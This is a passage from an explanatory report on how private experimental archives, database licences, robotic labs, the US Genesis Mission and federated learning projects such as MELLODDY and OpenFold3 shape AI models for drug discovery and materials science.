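Private data also have gaps because chemists mostly run ADMET tests on compounds that looked promising in earlier rounds, so models get few examples of the compounds chemists rejected. The ExpansionRx data have gaps of this kind. Inductive Bio wanted to calculate how much of each drug would remain in the blood under a once-daily dose, but only about 325 test compounds had all the measurements it needed. For those compounds, the model's predictions ranked the drug levels much as the real measurements did, with a Spearman correlation of 0.77. deepmirror's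 best solubility model was accurate for highly soluble compounds, which made up most of the data, but worse for poorly soluble ones, which chemists most need to be warned about.

### Isomorphic's closed model and Boltz-2

Co-folding models could matter more than ADMET models because they can predict whether a compound fits a protein before anyone makes the compound. The best-known open one is Boltz-2, which scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released in 2025. It also predicts how tightly a compound binds, which usually requires slow physics simulations.

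Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced a closed system called IsoDDE in February. On the hardest part of a public test, made up of structures unlike those the models had trained on, it was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3. On 334 pairs of antibodies and their targets, it made high-quality predictions 2.3 times as often as AlphaFold 3 and 19.8 times as often as Boltz-2. The company also says it predicts binding strength better than the physics simulations, without needing an experimental structure.

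The company has disclosed little about how it did this. In Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*, its machine-learning director, Michael Schaarschmidt, said its data strategy includes public data, synthetic data and sources the company will try to license. Its president, Max Jaderberg, credited computing power, data and algorithms, and said that other versions, including some for work with drug-company partners, use different data sources. Neither said how many private structures, if any, went into the published version.

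Outside scientists disagree about what explains the gap. Mohammed AlQuraishi of Columbia University, who is building open versions of AlphaFold, thought the results on unfamiliar molecules meant Isomorphic "must've done something pretty novel." Diego del Alamo of Takeda pointed out that Isomorphic had tried hard to get access to drug companies' private structures, so nobody outside knows how much those structures contributed. Gabriele Corso, who co-developed Boltz-2 and now runs the non-profit that maintains it, doubts that private data were essential, because his own team is still finding large improvements with public data. He has reason to prefer this explanation, since it means an open model can catch up.

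Isomorphic's own numbers give Corso some support. If IsoDDE beat Boltz-2 by 19.8 times and AlphaFold 3 by 2.3 times on the same antibody test, then AlphaFold 3 beat Boltz-2 by more than eight times. AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-2 both learned mainly from public structures, so differences in design, training or computing can produce a gap that large without private data.

But AlQuraishi's inference depends on the test molecules being unlike anything in the training data. Outsiders can check this against the Protein Data Bank, but not against any private structures the company used. If those included close relatives of the test molecules, the hard cases were easier than they looked.

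Measuring what private data adds would require training the same model with and without it and testing both versions on the same structures. Only Isomorphic can run that test on IsoDDE, but anyone can run one on an open system. *ADMET-EvO* (2026), for example, describes a research agent that changed the data, the chemical features and the model one at a time across 22 ADMET tasks. Adding carefully matched ChEMBL records improved results on 16 tasks, and the average improvement across all 22 was 3.5%. That was only about a fifth of the total improvement, and the rest came from better features and models. The added data were public ADMET records, so the share could be quite different for private structures.

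Public data on binding strength are also noisy, which makes Boltz-2 harder to judge. For the enzyme TNKS2, its predictions had a correlation of 0.77 with the measurements in BindingDB, a public database. This Week In Cheminformatics' *Issue #032* summarises a study which found that repeated measurements in BindingDB have a correlation of only about 0.56 with one another. If the measurement errors are random and independent, even a model that knew every compound's true binding strength could reach a correlation of only $\sqrt{0.56}$, or about 0.75.

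Boltz-2 therefore matched the database slightly better than a perfect model should. The gap between 0.77 and 0.75 is tiny, and the 0.56 may not apply to this enzyme. But the study also found that the test compounds closely resembled ones Boltz-2 had trained on, and the newsletter concludes that the model had probably memorized similar molecules. It could have learned the quirks of particular laboratories' tests in the same way.

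A company that has measured thousands of compounds with one consistent test could have an advantage in training models, because less noise in the records lets a model learn more and raises the accuracy it can reach. *Probabilistic Contrastive Pretraining for Multi-task ADME Property Prediction* (2026) notes that the ExpansionRx data and a similar set from the drug company Biogen each came from a single source that measured every property under very similar conditions, which is rare in public databases.

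### Which predictions private archives improve

A company's private records probably help it most in predicting results for its own later compounds, because the tests are the same and the chemistry is often similar. Merck's $R^2$ of 0.9 on its own LogD data is consistent with this, but Merck did not report how a model trained without its archive would have scored on those compounds.

These data also help projects that have few measurements of their own. deepmirror found that outside data improved its solubility predictions only slightly when it had the full ExpansionRx training set. When it cut that set to as few as 50 compounds, the outside data made a clear difference and still gave a useful model. An archive may save a company a round or two of testing at the start of a project and add less as the project's own results come in. Model performance seems to change fairly regularly with the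 amount of data. *Performance Insights for Small Molecule Drug Discovery Models* derives a scaling formula that accounts for 81% of the variation in performance across tests and amounts of data. A company could use such a formula to estimate what more records would be worth before paying for them.

Private structures look valuable for proteins and drug-like molecules that the Protein Data Bank barely covers, and an open co-folding model became more accurate when five companies trained it on their structures. The evidence that private data help is weakest for predicting binding strength. IsoDDE's results can't show whether they do, and the public measurements are so noisy that good and bad models are hard to tell apart.

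Laboratories use different methods to measure properties such as LogD and permeability, so another company's archive of these measurements may be worthless or harmful unless it comes with details of each test. A company that buys or copies such an archive may therefore get much less from it than the original owner does.

Inductive Bio, a start-up without decades of its own screening results, won both competitions, so archive size alone didn't decide them. For the ExpansionRx challenge, it first trained its models on records that partner companies contributed to a shared consortium, its own experiments, and public data from papers and patents. It then adjusted the models to Expansion's compounds. Merck finished behind it despite having a huge archive of its own.

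## Materials and chemistry data, and labs that can make more

Most of the experimental records in the big materials science and chemistry collections come from published papers and patents, whereas the companies that hold drug discovery archives mostly ran the experiments themselves. The organisations that gathered and checked the materials and chemistry records control them, and several now forbid customers to train AI models on them. Calculated data are mostly free. Records of failed syntheses are scarce everywhere, and companies with robotic laboratories are spending hundreds of millions of dollars to produce their own records.

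### Open collections

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory runs the Materials Project, which offers calculated properties for hundreds of thousands of structures and molecules. Berkeley Lab counted more than 400,000 registered users in 2023. Most of the data carry a CC BY 4.0 licence, which lets anyone reuse them, even commercially, if they credit the source. Meta uses the same licence for its large computed datasets, according to a table in *Zatom-2* (2026). These include OMat24, with more than 110 million calculations on solid materials, and OMol25, with more than 100 million on molecules.

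Meta attaches more conditions to its models. It trained one called UMA on five of its datasets, including those two, and released it under its own FAIR Chemistry License. Orbital Materials trained a competing model, ORB-v3, on Meta's open OMat24 data and released it under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence with fewer restrictions than Meta's. *Out-of-training properties in frozen interatomic potential embeddings are decodable* (2026) compares the two models, and its data come in two downloads because the licences differ.

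The Open Reaction Database is the main open collection of chemical reactions. It holds about two million reactions, most of them from US patents. Anyone who publishes an adapted version of the data has to use the same licence.

### Licensed collections

FIZ Karlsruhe, a non-profit German institute, owns the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD). PSDI's *Web Access to Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD Web)* lists more than 325,000 entries. FIZ Karlsruhe's *General Terms and Conditions* (2021) prohibit "automatic download of data, text mining or the indexing" of the contents by customers. A university can download at most 20,000 records, about 6% of the database, and publish at most 20. The terms have no clause on AI, but these limits prevent customers from training a model on the whole database.

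A 2019 EU directive lets research organisations mine material they can lawfully access, even if a contract forbids it. A German university may therefore be able to mine the ICSD when a start-up with a similar subscription cannot.

The Cambridge Crystallographic Data Centre (CCDC), a British charity, maintains the Cambridge Structural Database of organic and metal-organic compounds. The database has over 1.3 million structures, according to Research.fi's *Cambridge Structural Database* (2025). In March 2025, CCDC's *Can I redistribute data from the CSD?* said that customers with a full paid licence could use the data in "the training of algorithms and models". But CCDC's current standard contract, *Licence Terms*, forbids customers from using the data to "Train, Finetune, adapt, or otherwise configure any AI System" without a separate agreement. The ban also covers embeddings, which are lists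 of numbers that let software search records by similarity.

CCDC allows what it calls transient use. A chemist can give records to an AI system to get an answer, provided the system doesn't learn from them and the provider soon deletes them. A laboratory therefore can't fit a ranking model to the database, but it can probably use one that works from a prompt, pasting in a few hundred entries each time it wants a forecast. It may also publish data from up to 100 entries in a paper without asking permission.

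CAS, a division of the American Chemical Society, sells its SciFinder search tool to universities under *Terms of Use* (2026) that forbid scientists to use it "for the purposes of machine learning" or put its content into any large language model, even a private one. Each user may store at most 5,000 records. Ordinary subscriptions for companies and governments carry the same AI ban, and CAS invites anyone who needs such access to ask about other services. CAS also offers subscribers its own AI assistant, CAS Newton.

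Elsevier owns Reaxys, which has more than 70 million reactions. Elsevier's 2022 guidelines, *Use of Reaxys*, allowed researchers to publish a trained model only if it was "based on only max 100 Reaxys data points", which would rule out nearly all useful models. The company's general contract for licensed datasets, *Product Specific Terms and Conditions for Datasets*, allows AI use only in a closed system that doesn't train on the data or pass its outputs to anyone else. That contract doesn't name Reaxys, and Elsevier may have agreed to different terms with individual customers.

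| Collection | Contents | Standard terms for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Materials Project | Calculated properties | Open, except for some non-commercial data |
| Meta's OMat24 and OMol25 | Calculated properties | Open, including commercial use |
| Open Reaction Database | Reactions, mostly from patents | Open, with adaptations under the same licence |
| ICSD | Inorganic crystal structures | No text mining or automatic download, and no clause naming AI |
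| Cambridge Structural Database | Organic and metal-organic structures | No training without agreement, but transient use allowed |
| CAS SciFinder | Chemical literature, substances and reactions | No machine learning and no use in language models |
| Reaxys | Reactions and compound properties | Published models limited to 100 data points (2022) |

Companies with enough money can often negotiate exceptions to these bans. *Online Databases* (2025), the terms of the German chemical engineering society DECHEMA, prohibits AI training but offers special contracts for it. In July 2026, FIZ Karlsruhe's *ICSD data provide the basis for a new global AI initiative* (2026) announced that the ICSD would supply experimental data to the AI Materials Foundry, a network that the start-up CuspAI set up with more than 45 partners, including Nvidia, Meta and Samsung. FIZ Karlsruhe did not disclose the price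 or say who will own the resulting models.

Database owners have a reasonable case for charging, since someone has to collect the structures and correct the errors. CCDC says licence fees keep it going as a charity. But licence terms also affect which science others can check. Nguyen, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Computed materials proposals depart from the structural memory of experimental discovery*, analysed 167,500 ICSD entries but could not share the raw files. Microsoft's *MatterGen* (2023), a model that designs new crystals, used the ICSD mostly for reference and testing. Its developers kept structures found only in the ICSD out of the training data so that they could test the model on them.

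### Calculations and syntheses

The open materials collections consist largely of results from density functional theory, a way of approximating the energy of a material's electrons. Researchers use these energies to estimate whether a compound is stable. They compare it with every mixture of other known compounds that has the same overall composition:

$$E_{d} = E - \min_{a}\sum_i a_i E_i ,$$

where $E$ is the compound's energy per atom, the $E_i$ are those of the competing compounds, and the weights $a_i$ give each one's share of the atoms in the mixture. Suppose the best mixture averages −1.95 electronvolts per atom. A new compound at −2.00 has $E_d = -0.05$ and counts as stable. One at −1.90 has $E_d = +0.05$, so it could lower its energy by breaking up into the mixture.

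Anyone who repeats a calculation with the same software and settings will get almost the same result, so nobody can keep a monopoly on calculated data by secrecy. Computing power is still a barrier. OMol25 took about six billion processor-core hours, which would occupy 100,000 cores for nearly seven years. But a company with enough computers can remove that barrier for everyone else by publishing its data, as Meta did with OMol25.

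Calculating a compound's stability doesn't show how to make it. Diamond is slightly less stable than graphite and exists anyway, while many compounds that are stable according to calculations have never formed in a furnace because a competing reaction is faster. Whether a compound forms depends on the ingredients, the temperature and the heating time. To learn which conditions work, a rival has to run the reaction or get the record from someone who did.

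Nguyen and colleagues measured how much calculated materials differ from those that chemists have made. They grouped the ICSD's structures into families and checked how often other structures fell within a family known by 2010. About 61% of the real materials reported after 2010 did, compared with 36% of calculated materials from the Materials Project. Chemists usually work outwards from compounds they already know how to make, but the calculations aren't limited in this way.

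A laboratory could use this distance to decide which materials to try first. But Nguyen and colleagues could not turn it into a probability of success, because nobody has collected enough results from synthesis campaigns with the failures included.

### What GNoME published and what it kept

Google DeepMind's GNoME project shows how a company can share a great deal and still hold back the part most useful for ranking. The project started from about 48,000 materials that calculations had found to be stable (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023, *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*). Its model proposed new crystals and predicted which would be stable. Researchers checked the best candidates with density functional theory and used the results in the next round of training.

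Google DeepMind (2023) reports that the share of checked candidates that proved stable rose from under 10% to over 80%. This is probably the clearest public example of the feedback loop in which more records lead to better choices. The loop ran entirely on computers, though, where every check uses the same method and takes hours instead of weeks.

Google DeepMind's project found 2.2 million crystals and published the 381,000 most stable. According to its public code page, *Materials Discovery* (2023), an addition in August 2024 brought the published total to over 520,000. The release includes the crystals' structures and energies and the code that defines the models, but not the trained models. In mid-2025 the page still listed the search paths and training settings as "upcoming".

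GNoME's search paths would show which candidates the model tried and in what order. These paths and the results for unstable candidates make up GNoME's outcome archive. Outsiders have its successes and near misses but few of its failures.

The licence also forbids commercial use. When the Materials Project recalculated about 120,000 GNoME materials, it had to give them a non-commercial licence as well. A label in the data identifies the affected records, according to a forum answer in *DeepMind GNoME project*.

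Holding back these calculations gave Google only a limited advantage, because Meta released OMat24, which deliberately includes many unstable arrangements of atoms, less than a year after GNoME came out. The bigger gap is in synthesis. Google DeepMind counted 736 of its materials that other laboratories had independently made, about 0.2% of the original release. Nguyen and colleagues found that none of 5,000 published structures they examined shared a formula with any ICSD entry from after 1980. Their copy of the ICSD ended in 2015, so it would miss materials made since then.

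### What failed reactions add

In *Machine-learning-assisted materials discovery using failed experiments* (2016), Paul Raccuglia and colleagues tested whether records of failed experiments could help choose new ones. They copied almost 4,000 reactions, most of them unpublished, from the notebooks of a Haverford College laboratory that grew crystals by heating metal salts with organic molecules in water. They graded each outcome on a four-step scale from no solid to a large single crystal.

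A model trained on these records recommended conditions for organic ingredients that the laboratory had not used before. Its recommendations worked 89% of the time, compared with 78% for conditions that chemists chose from experience. The gain is modest, but it came from records the laboratory already had.

Several of the same researchers later found that chemists' habits bias the records of past experiments. Xiwen Jia and colleagues reported in *Anthropogenic biases in chemical reaction data hinder exploratory inorganic synthesis* (2019) that 17% of the organic ingredients appeared in 79% of the published compounds of this type. They then ran 548 reactions with randomly chosen ingredients and conditions, and popular choices succeeded no more often than unpopular ones. Models trained on a small set of random experiments beat models trained on a larger set that people had chosen. At least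 in this area of chemistry, a newcomer without any notebooks could therefore catch up by running a few hundred experiments with widely varied ingredients and conditions.

In *Machine Learning for Chemical Reactivity* (2022), Felix Strieth-Kalthoff and colleagues took good reaction datasets and introduced the faults of published literature, such as measurement error and a shortage of poor yields. The loss of negative examples was especially damaging.

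Drug companies have far more notebooks than Haverford, but the results of using them have been mixed. Mandana Saebi and colleagues, in *On the use of real-world datasets for reaction yield prediction* (2023), trained models on 781 reactions from AstraZeneca's electronic notebooks. All were Buchwald–Hartwig reactions, which join a nitrogen atom to a carbon ring. The model that had matched or beaten earlier ones on data from automated experiments could not predict the notebook yields.

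Sparse coverage may be the reason. AstraZeneca's chemists had used 340 different ring compounds, 260 nitrogen compounds, 24 ligands (molecules that tune the catalyst), 15 bases and 15 solvents. That makes about 477 million possible combinations, of which the notebooks covered 781. The automated dataset for the same reaction used far fewer ingredients, and its roughly 4,000 results covered nearly all the possible combinations, so a model could easily fill in the few gaps. Notebook yields also depend on who ran the reaction and how carefully they purified the product.

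The strongest result with company records came from AbbVie. In *Incorporating Synthetic Accessibility in Drug Design* (2024), Priyanka Raghavan and colleagues used 15 years of the company's records of parallel synthesis, in which chemists make many related compounds side by side, to predict yields for the Suzuki reaction, a common way to join two carbon rings. Their model often predicted yields, and whether a reaction would work at all, more accurately than expert medicinal chemists. When it predicted that an ingredient would fail, the researchers could use it to find a similar one that was more likely to work.

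Even so, the model was only modestly accurate for ingredients missing from its training data. AbbVie's records have an advantage over ordinary notebooks because parallel synthesis repeats similar procedures. The value of a company's archive therefore depends heavily on how uniform its experiments were. This limits what a rival could gain by stealing ordinary notebooks.

Some company records have become public. In 2024 Emma King-Smith and colleagues at the University of Cambridge and Pfizer released records of more than 39,000 reactions from automated screening. Their paper, *Probing the chemical 'reactome' with high-throughput experimentation data*, describes a method for finding which ingredients affect a reaction's outcome and where the data are biased.

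### Robots that can rebuild an archive

Self-driving labs can run uniform experiments and log every failure, which could make inherited notebooks less important. In its first test, in 2023, one such lab, the A-Lab, spent 17 days trying to make materials that calculations had predicted. It tried 355 recipes, of which 37% produced the intended material and more than 200 gave negative results.

At that pace, the A-Lab could match the size of Haverford's archive in about six months, or run as many experiments as Jia and colleagues' random set in 26 days. These comparisons are rough because the A-Lab heats powders, while Haverford's chemists ran reactions in hot water in sealed vessels. Other chemistry can go faster. In 2020, a mobile robot at the University of Liverpool ran 688 experiments on light-driven catalysts in eight days.

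A fast lab can still produce wrong records. The A-Lab's developers first reported that it had made 41 of 58 target materials, most of them new. Chemists including Leslie Schoop and Robert Palgrave reanalysed its published X-ray data and concluded that it had discovered no new materials. Many samples seemed to be known compounds that the software had misidentified. The corrected results, which Nguyen and colleagues used, have 57 targets and label some of them "inconclusive". Outsiders could find these errors because the data were public. A company with a private robotic lab would have to catch such errors itself before training its next model on them.

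Private investors and governments have put a lot of money into such laboratories:

- **Periodic Labs** raised $300 million in September 2025, in its first funding round. Its founders are Liam Fedus, a former vice-president of research at OpenAI, and Ekin Dogus Cubuk, who had led the GNoME team at Google DeepMind. The company is building robotic laboratories for physics and chemistry, with new superconductors among its first goals.
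- **Lila Sciences**, which covers biology, chemistry and materials, had raised $550 million by October 2025. Nvidia's venture arm is among its investors. Lila calls its automated laboratories "AI Science Factories".
- **The Acceleration Consortium** at the University of Toronto received a grant of 200 million Canadian dollars from the Canadian government in 2023 to develop self-driving labs.

At launch, Periodic's founders said they wanted their own laboratories because the experiments would produce large amounts of data that nobody else had, including negative results. Periodic, which Cubuk co-founded after GNoME, is therefore collecting the kind of evidence that GNoME lacked, and nothing in this plan requires the company to share it.

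Robots may well make old archives less of an advantage while creating new private ones. A start-up can now build a useful set of synthesis records in months, so a chemical company's decades of notebooks protect it less from competitors. But most of the money is going to companies whose value depends on keeping their new records private. Robots also make it easier for established companies to add to their archives.

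*The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier*, an essay on how language models improve, gives another reason to expect this. Models got much better at coding partly because developers had published many of their intermediate steps and corrections. Scientists mostly publish only the finished paper. Generated data can't replace experimental results as easily as it can mathematical proofs, because someone has to check the answer in a laboratory. If so, the first companies to record experiments in full may have an advantage that is hard to copy, as long as they keep their models private.

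### The Genesis Mission

It is unclear how the Genesis Mission, a large effort funded by the US government, will affect who controls experimental records. President Trump launched it by executive order in November 2025, directing the Energy Department to build a platform that connects federal scientific datasets with the national laboratories' supercomputers, AI models and robotic laboratories. Washenko (2026), in *US outlines its $5 billion Genesis Mission to boost science with AI*, reported that several other agencies were contributing. The department had chosen 297 projects by October 2026 (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026). Japan joined as the first international partner in a $1 billion agreement.

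AI companies supply the mission and may also use its data. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) lists Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the contributors to the mission's consortium. Much of the $2.4 billion is AI tools and computing credits, not cash. A scientist who uses these credits may send unpublished results to a company that also does its own research, which raises the same concern as the dispute over Claude and the Copenhagen group's enzymes. Periodic Labs was one of 24 organisations that signed early collaboration agreements with the department in December 2025.

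The executive order lets outside partners use the platform if they pass vetting and follow the department's rules on security, privacy and export control. The order covers proprietary datasets as well as federal ones, so a company might contribute records that other partners can't see. It leaves the ownership rules to the department, which has to set policies on who owns and can license the results, including discoveries from AI-directed experiments, and on how to protect trade secrets.

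Until an agreement says otherwise, older federal rules give some idea of what partners can keep:

1. **Grants.** A university or company that receives a standard federal grant normally owns the inventions that come from it. The government can obtain and publish the data produced under the grant, but it doesn't have to.
2. **Joint research with a national laboratory.** Under a cooperative research and development agreement, the parties can keep commercially valuable results confidential for up to five years, even if the laboratory's own staff produced them.
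3. **Use of a national facility.** Scientists who plan to publish can usually use the Energy Department's shared research facilities without charge. A company that wants to keep its results private pays the full cost.

These rules would produce very different archives from the same robots. Under the first rule, failed syntheses might stay on a university's server because nobody has asked for them. A five-year embargo could cover most of the time that quickly outdated records are useful. Under the third rule, a company could leave with a complete private archive, although taxpayers would not have paid for the experiments.

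Darío Gil, who runs the Genesis Mission, wants to build an "Internet of Science", Zhang (2026) reported in November in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*. Gil disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds to Genesis. If it were, some of the new shared infrastructure would be built with money taken from the ordinary laboratories that are supposed to use it and supply its data.

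## Training shared models without sharing the data

Companies that will not publish their records can still let competitors' models learn from them. In federated learning, each company trains a copy of the same model on its own computers and shares only the changes to the model. Supporters argue that this gives rivals most of the benefit of pooling their archives while keeping every record secret. Drug companies have taken the idea furthest, and two of their projects give some idea of how useful pooling is.

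### Sharing compounds first

Drug companies traded compounds before they shared what they had learned from testing them. In 2015 AstraZeneca and Sanofi agreed to swap 210,000 compounds from their screening libraries, along with the chemical structures. Each company got new molecules to test against its own proteins without sharing its old test results.

The European Lead Factory, a public–private programme that started in 2013, set up a joint compound library. Seven drug companies contributed about 300,000 compounds, and academic groups and small firms aimed to add up to 200,000 more. An outside scientist could propose a protein, and the programme would test the library against it. Software called the Honest Data Broker revealed structures only for a short list of hits, so contributors didn't have to show rivals their whole collections.

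Some groups have pooled results outright. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* describes ATOM, a consortium that combines databases from government, industry and universities. *A Simple Framework for Collaborative Development of Predictive Models* reports that, in toxicology, companies have shared more than 10,000 safety studies. But most companies won't hand over results on compounds they may still want to patent or sell, and federated learning is meant for those records.

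### How several companies train one model

A federated project usually runs in a loop:

1. The companies agree on a starting model and a common format, and each converts its own records.
2. Each company trains its copy of the model on its own records for a short time.
3. Each sends the resulting changes in the model's weights to a server.
4. The server averages the changes, applies them to the shared model and sends it back.
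5. The companies repeat steps 2 to 4, often hundreds of times, and test the model on records that they kept out of training.

If $w_t$ is the shared model's weights after round $t$, and $w_t^{(k)}$ is what company $k$ has after training on its own records, the server computes

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_k a_k \left(w_t^{(k)} - w_t\right),$$

where the shares $a_k$ add up to 1. Suppose one weight is 0.50, and three companies' training moves it to 0.56, 0.53 and 0.47. With equal shares, the new value is 0.52. The companies can also set the shares in proportion to how many records each one holds, which gives the largest archive the most influence.

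If the server combines the companies' gradients (the adjustments to the model computed from their data) after every training step, the result is essentially the same as training on all the records in one place. MELLODDY worked this way, according to *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (2022). Bigger models produce too much data to send after every step, so each company trains its own copy for longer between rounds, and the copies drift apart. Methods such as DiLoCo, which Apheris has tested on two co-folding models, let companies synchronise even less often.

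The server can add up the companies' updates without seeing any single one. In one common method, each pair of companies agrees on a secret random number, which one of them adds to its update and the other subtracts. Say companies A, B and C want to send 3, 5 and 1. The secret numbers are 40 for A and B, −12 for A and C, and 7 for B and C. A sends 3 + 40 − 12 = 31, B sends 5 − 40 + 7 = −28, and C sends 1 + 12 − 7 = 6. The server can't work out a company's update from its message, but the three messages add up to 9, the true total.

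### What can still leak

An unprotected update can give away the record behind it. Suppose the model's first layer takes numbers $x_j$ that describe which chemical groups a compound contains, multiplies them by weights $W_{ij}$ and adds a constant $b_i$. When a company trains on one compound, the gradients of the error $L$ are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}} = \delta_i\, x_j, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b_i} = \delta_i ,$$

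where $\delta_i$ is how strongly unit $i$ of that layer affects the error. Anyone who divides the first by the second gets $x_j$, and with it a description of the compound. Training on many compounds at once blurs this, and secret numbers hide each company's update from the server. They can't help if there are only two companies, because each can subtract its own update from the total. In a group of five, four would have to work together to expose the fifth.

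The finished model can also leak information about its training data. Models are often more confident about examples they trained on, so a member could ask the model about a compound and guess from its confidence whether a rival had tested it, even if the test result stayed hidden.

Before releasing a model, a company can test whether it reveals which compounds were in the training records. For example, the company can take 1,000 compounds from those records and 1,000 similar ones that it held back, then have an attack program guess which are which. The attack has failed if the program is right only about half the time, as it would be by chance, while a rate of 65% means the model is leaking. Adding random noise to the updates reduces the leak but usually makes the model somewhat less accurate.

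Apheris, which runs the AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network, says that such attacks confirm that its models don't leak sensitive information. A failed attack is good evidence that a model resists that attack, but weaker evidence that it would resist a cleverer one. Members also keep the weights, so a rival could attack the model again years later with better methods.

*Splitting chemical structure data sets for federated privacy-preserving machine learning* explains that the MELLODDY partners could not even compare their molecules with one another's, since similarities would show where a rival was working. But if one company trains on a compound and another tests the model on a near-copy, the model looks better than it is. The companies therefore need a rule for splitting compounds between training and testing that each can apply alone. For example, each could reduce its compounds to their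 core rings and assign every core to training or testing by the same formula, so that compounds with the same core always end up in the same set.

Some information will leak even if all of this works, because the project is meant to share what can be learned from the records. If the joint model is surprisingly good on an obscure family of proteins, members can guess that one of the others has worked on it.

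### MELLODDY

MELLODDY brought together ten drug companies, including AstraZeneca, Bayer and GSK, with EU support. Its training set, described in *MELLODDY* (Heyndrickx, Mervin and colleagues, 2023), contained more than 2.6 billion results on over 21 million compounds from more than 40,000 assays. This covered only about 0.3% of the possible combinations of compound and assay.

The companies jointly trained the layers that turn a molecule's structure into a numerical summary. Each company kept its own final layers private, and these turned the summary into predictions for its assays. So no company had to reveal which proteins it was studying or make its assays match another company's. In the ExpansionRx challenge, deepmirror later used separate outputs for a similar reason.

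All ten companies got better models than they had trained alone, but the gains were small. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* reports them with a measure called the relative improvement of proximity to perfection:

$$\frac{\text{score of the joint model} - \text{score of the company's own model}}{1 - \text{score of the company's own model}} .$$

The joint model closed 4% of the remaining gap to a perfect score when sorting compounds into active and inactive, and 2% when predicting measured values.

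| Task | Companies' own models | Gain | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active or inactive (area under the precision–recall curve) | 0.6 to 0.8 | 4% of the remaining distance | 0.700 becomes 0.712 |
| Measured value ($R^2$) | 0.3 to 0.4 | 2% of the remaining distance | 0.350 becomes 0.363 |

If the predictions are well calibrated, raising $R^2$ from 0.350 to 0.363 raises the correlation from about 0.59 to about 0.60. By the formula for expected gain, the top-ranked candidate would then be less than 2% better on average. Scannell and Bosley found that accuracy matters more than volume, but they were considering increases of 0.1 in the correlation, roughly nine times as large as this one.

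The measure slightly understates the project's gain, because noisy measurements make a perfect score impossible. But even if noise caps $R^2$ at 0.6, the joint model achieved only about 5% of the possible improvement, which is small for a model trained on ten companies' archives.

More encouragingly, the joint models could make confident predictions for more compounds, with a median increase of 12% across the partners. This matters to chemists moving into unfamiliar chemistry, where a company's own model usually can't make a confident prediction.

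The gains were also much larger for assays of safety and of how the body handles a drug, probably because every company runs some version of these tests on most of its serious candidates, while companies often work on different target proteins. Pooling probably helps most when members have run similar tests on different molecules.

Adding more data, including rough results from bulk screening, kept improving the models, but by less each time. Each of these large companies may already have had enough data when the project began that more would bring only small gains.

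Pooling also can't supply results from experiments that nobody has run. BioCentury's *Federated learning tests its limits in drug discovery* (2026) reports that the whole industry has too few results on how drugs behave in living animals and on whether they work in patients.

### The OpenFold3 result

A much larger improvement came from protein structures. In March 2025 AbbVie and Johnson & Johnson backed a project to improve OpenFold3, an open co-folding model from AlQuraishi's laboratory at Columbia. Astex Pharmaceuticals, Bristol Myers Squibb and Takeda joined that October (Apheris, *AISB Network Expands Federated OpenFold3 Initiative with Three New Pharma Contributors*, 2025).

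Each company brought several thousand structures of proteins with small molecules bound to them. According to Apheris' *A new operational standard for industrial federation*, the companies had prepared them under different conventions, so they first had to agree, without seeing one another's structures, on a format, quality thresholds and a way of splitting the data. Nobody could inspect the combined set, so each company checked its own part, and they settled discrepancies by discussion.

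Training then used 80 H100 chips for almost a month, 16 at each company. At $3 per chip per hour, that is roughly $170,000, or $35,000 per company. Every ten steps, each company sent an update of about 2 gigabytes. The server waited for all five before averaging them, so that data from companies with faster computers would not count for more. A company that took 24 seconds longer than the others each round would delay everyone by more than three hours over 500 rounds. The software that combined the updates also had a fault that used up the server's memory until the run crashed, which the team had to fix.

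Apheris' *AlphaFold is running out of data* reports the result of training on 20,167 private structures. The companies tested the model on another 1,056 structures that it was not trained on, and counted the high-quality interfaces and correct poses. An interface is high-quality if it scores at least 0.8 out of 1 for how closely the predicted distances between the compound and the surrounding protein match the real ones. A pose is correct if the predicted position of the compound is within 2 ångströms of the real one, a little more than the distance between two bonded carbon atoms.

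| Model | High-quality interfaces | Correct poses |
|---|---|---|
| OpenFold3 before the joint training | 35.6% | 28.9% |
| Average public model | 38.4% | 32.2% |
| Best public model tested | about 41% | about 37% |
| OpenFold3 after the joint training | 52.1% | 46.8% |

The average for public models comes from Apheris' *Superior drug discovery models, built on federated data*, and the figures for the best public model are calculated from the 11- and 10-point leads that Apheris reports on the network's page. The model got about 174 more interfaces and 189 more poses right than before. Chance can't plausibly explain gains that large, because the margin of error on each percentage is about 3 points with 1,056 independent structures. The margin would be somewhat wider if many of the structures show the same few proteins.

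This comes close to the with-and-without test that only Isomorphic can run on IsoDDE, and it suggests that private structures can matter a great deal. In *AlphaFold Has a Data Problem*, David Wych wrote that drug companies should publish their structures, but he suspected, wrongly on this benchmark, that the structures would make little difference because models did not mainly need more of the same kind of data.

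He may still be right about what ultimately limits the models. Woody Sherman, who chairs the consortium behind OpenFold, made the related point in Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions* that proteins in cells move and sit in water and ions, which neither AI predictions nor crystal snapshots capture. Even after the extra training, the model got more than half of the poses wrong.

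One weakness of the result as an argument for pooling is that the test structures came from the same five companies as the training data. The result shows what a member can expect on its own kind of chemistry, but a company outside the group might see a smaller improvement.

The choice of baseline matters more. In MELLODDY, the joint model was compared with what each company could do with its own archive. The OpenFold3 figures start from a model trained on public data, so they combine the benefit of using private structures with the benefit of pooling them. Apheris says the joint model also beat every model trained on a single company's structures, but its summaries don't include the margins. Pooling added less than 3 points if one company's structures alone would have raised correct poses from 28.9% to 44%, but almost 12 if they would have raised them only to 35%.

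A company may be able to do a lot alone. Apheris' *Co-folding models that hold up on your targets* describes training OpenFold3 on just ten structures of the enzyme phosphodiesterase 10. After training, the model found the correct pose for a compound it had previously placed poorly, and it did better on 17 other structures. The computing cost under $100. This is one example chosen by a company that sells the software, but it fits the pattern in AI research, where a few records from the right setting helped more than many from elsewhere.

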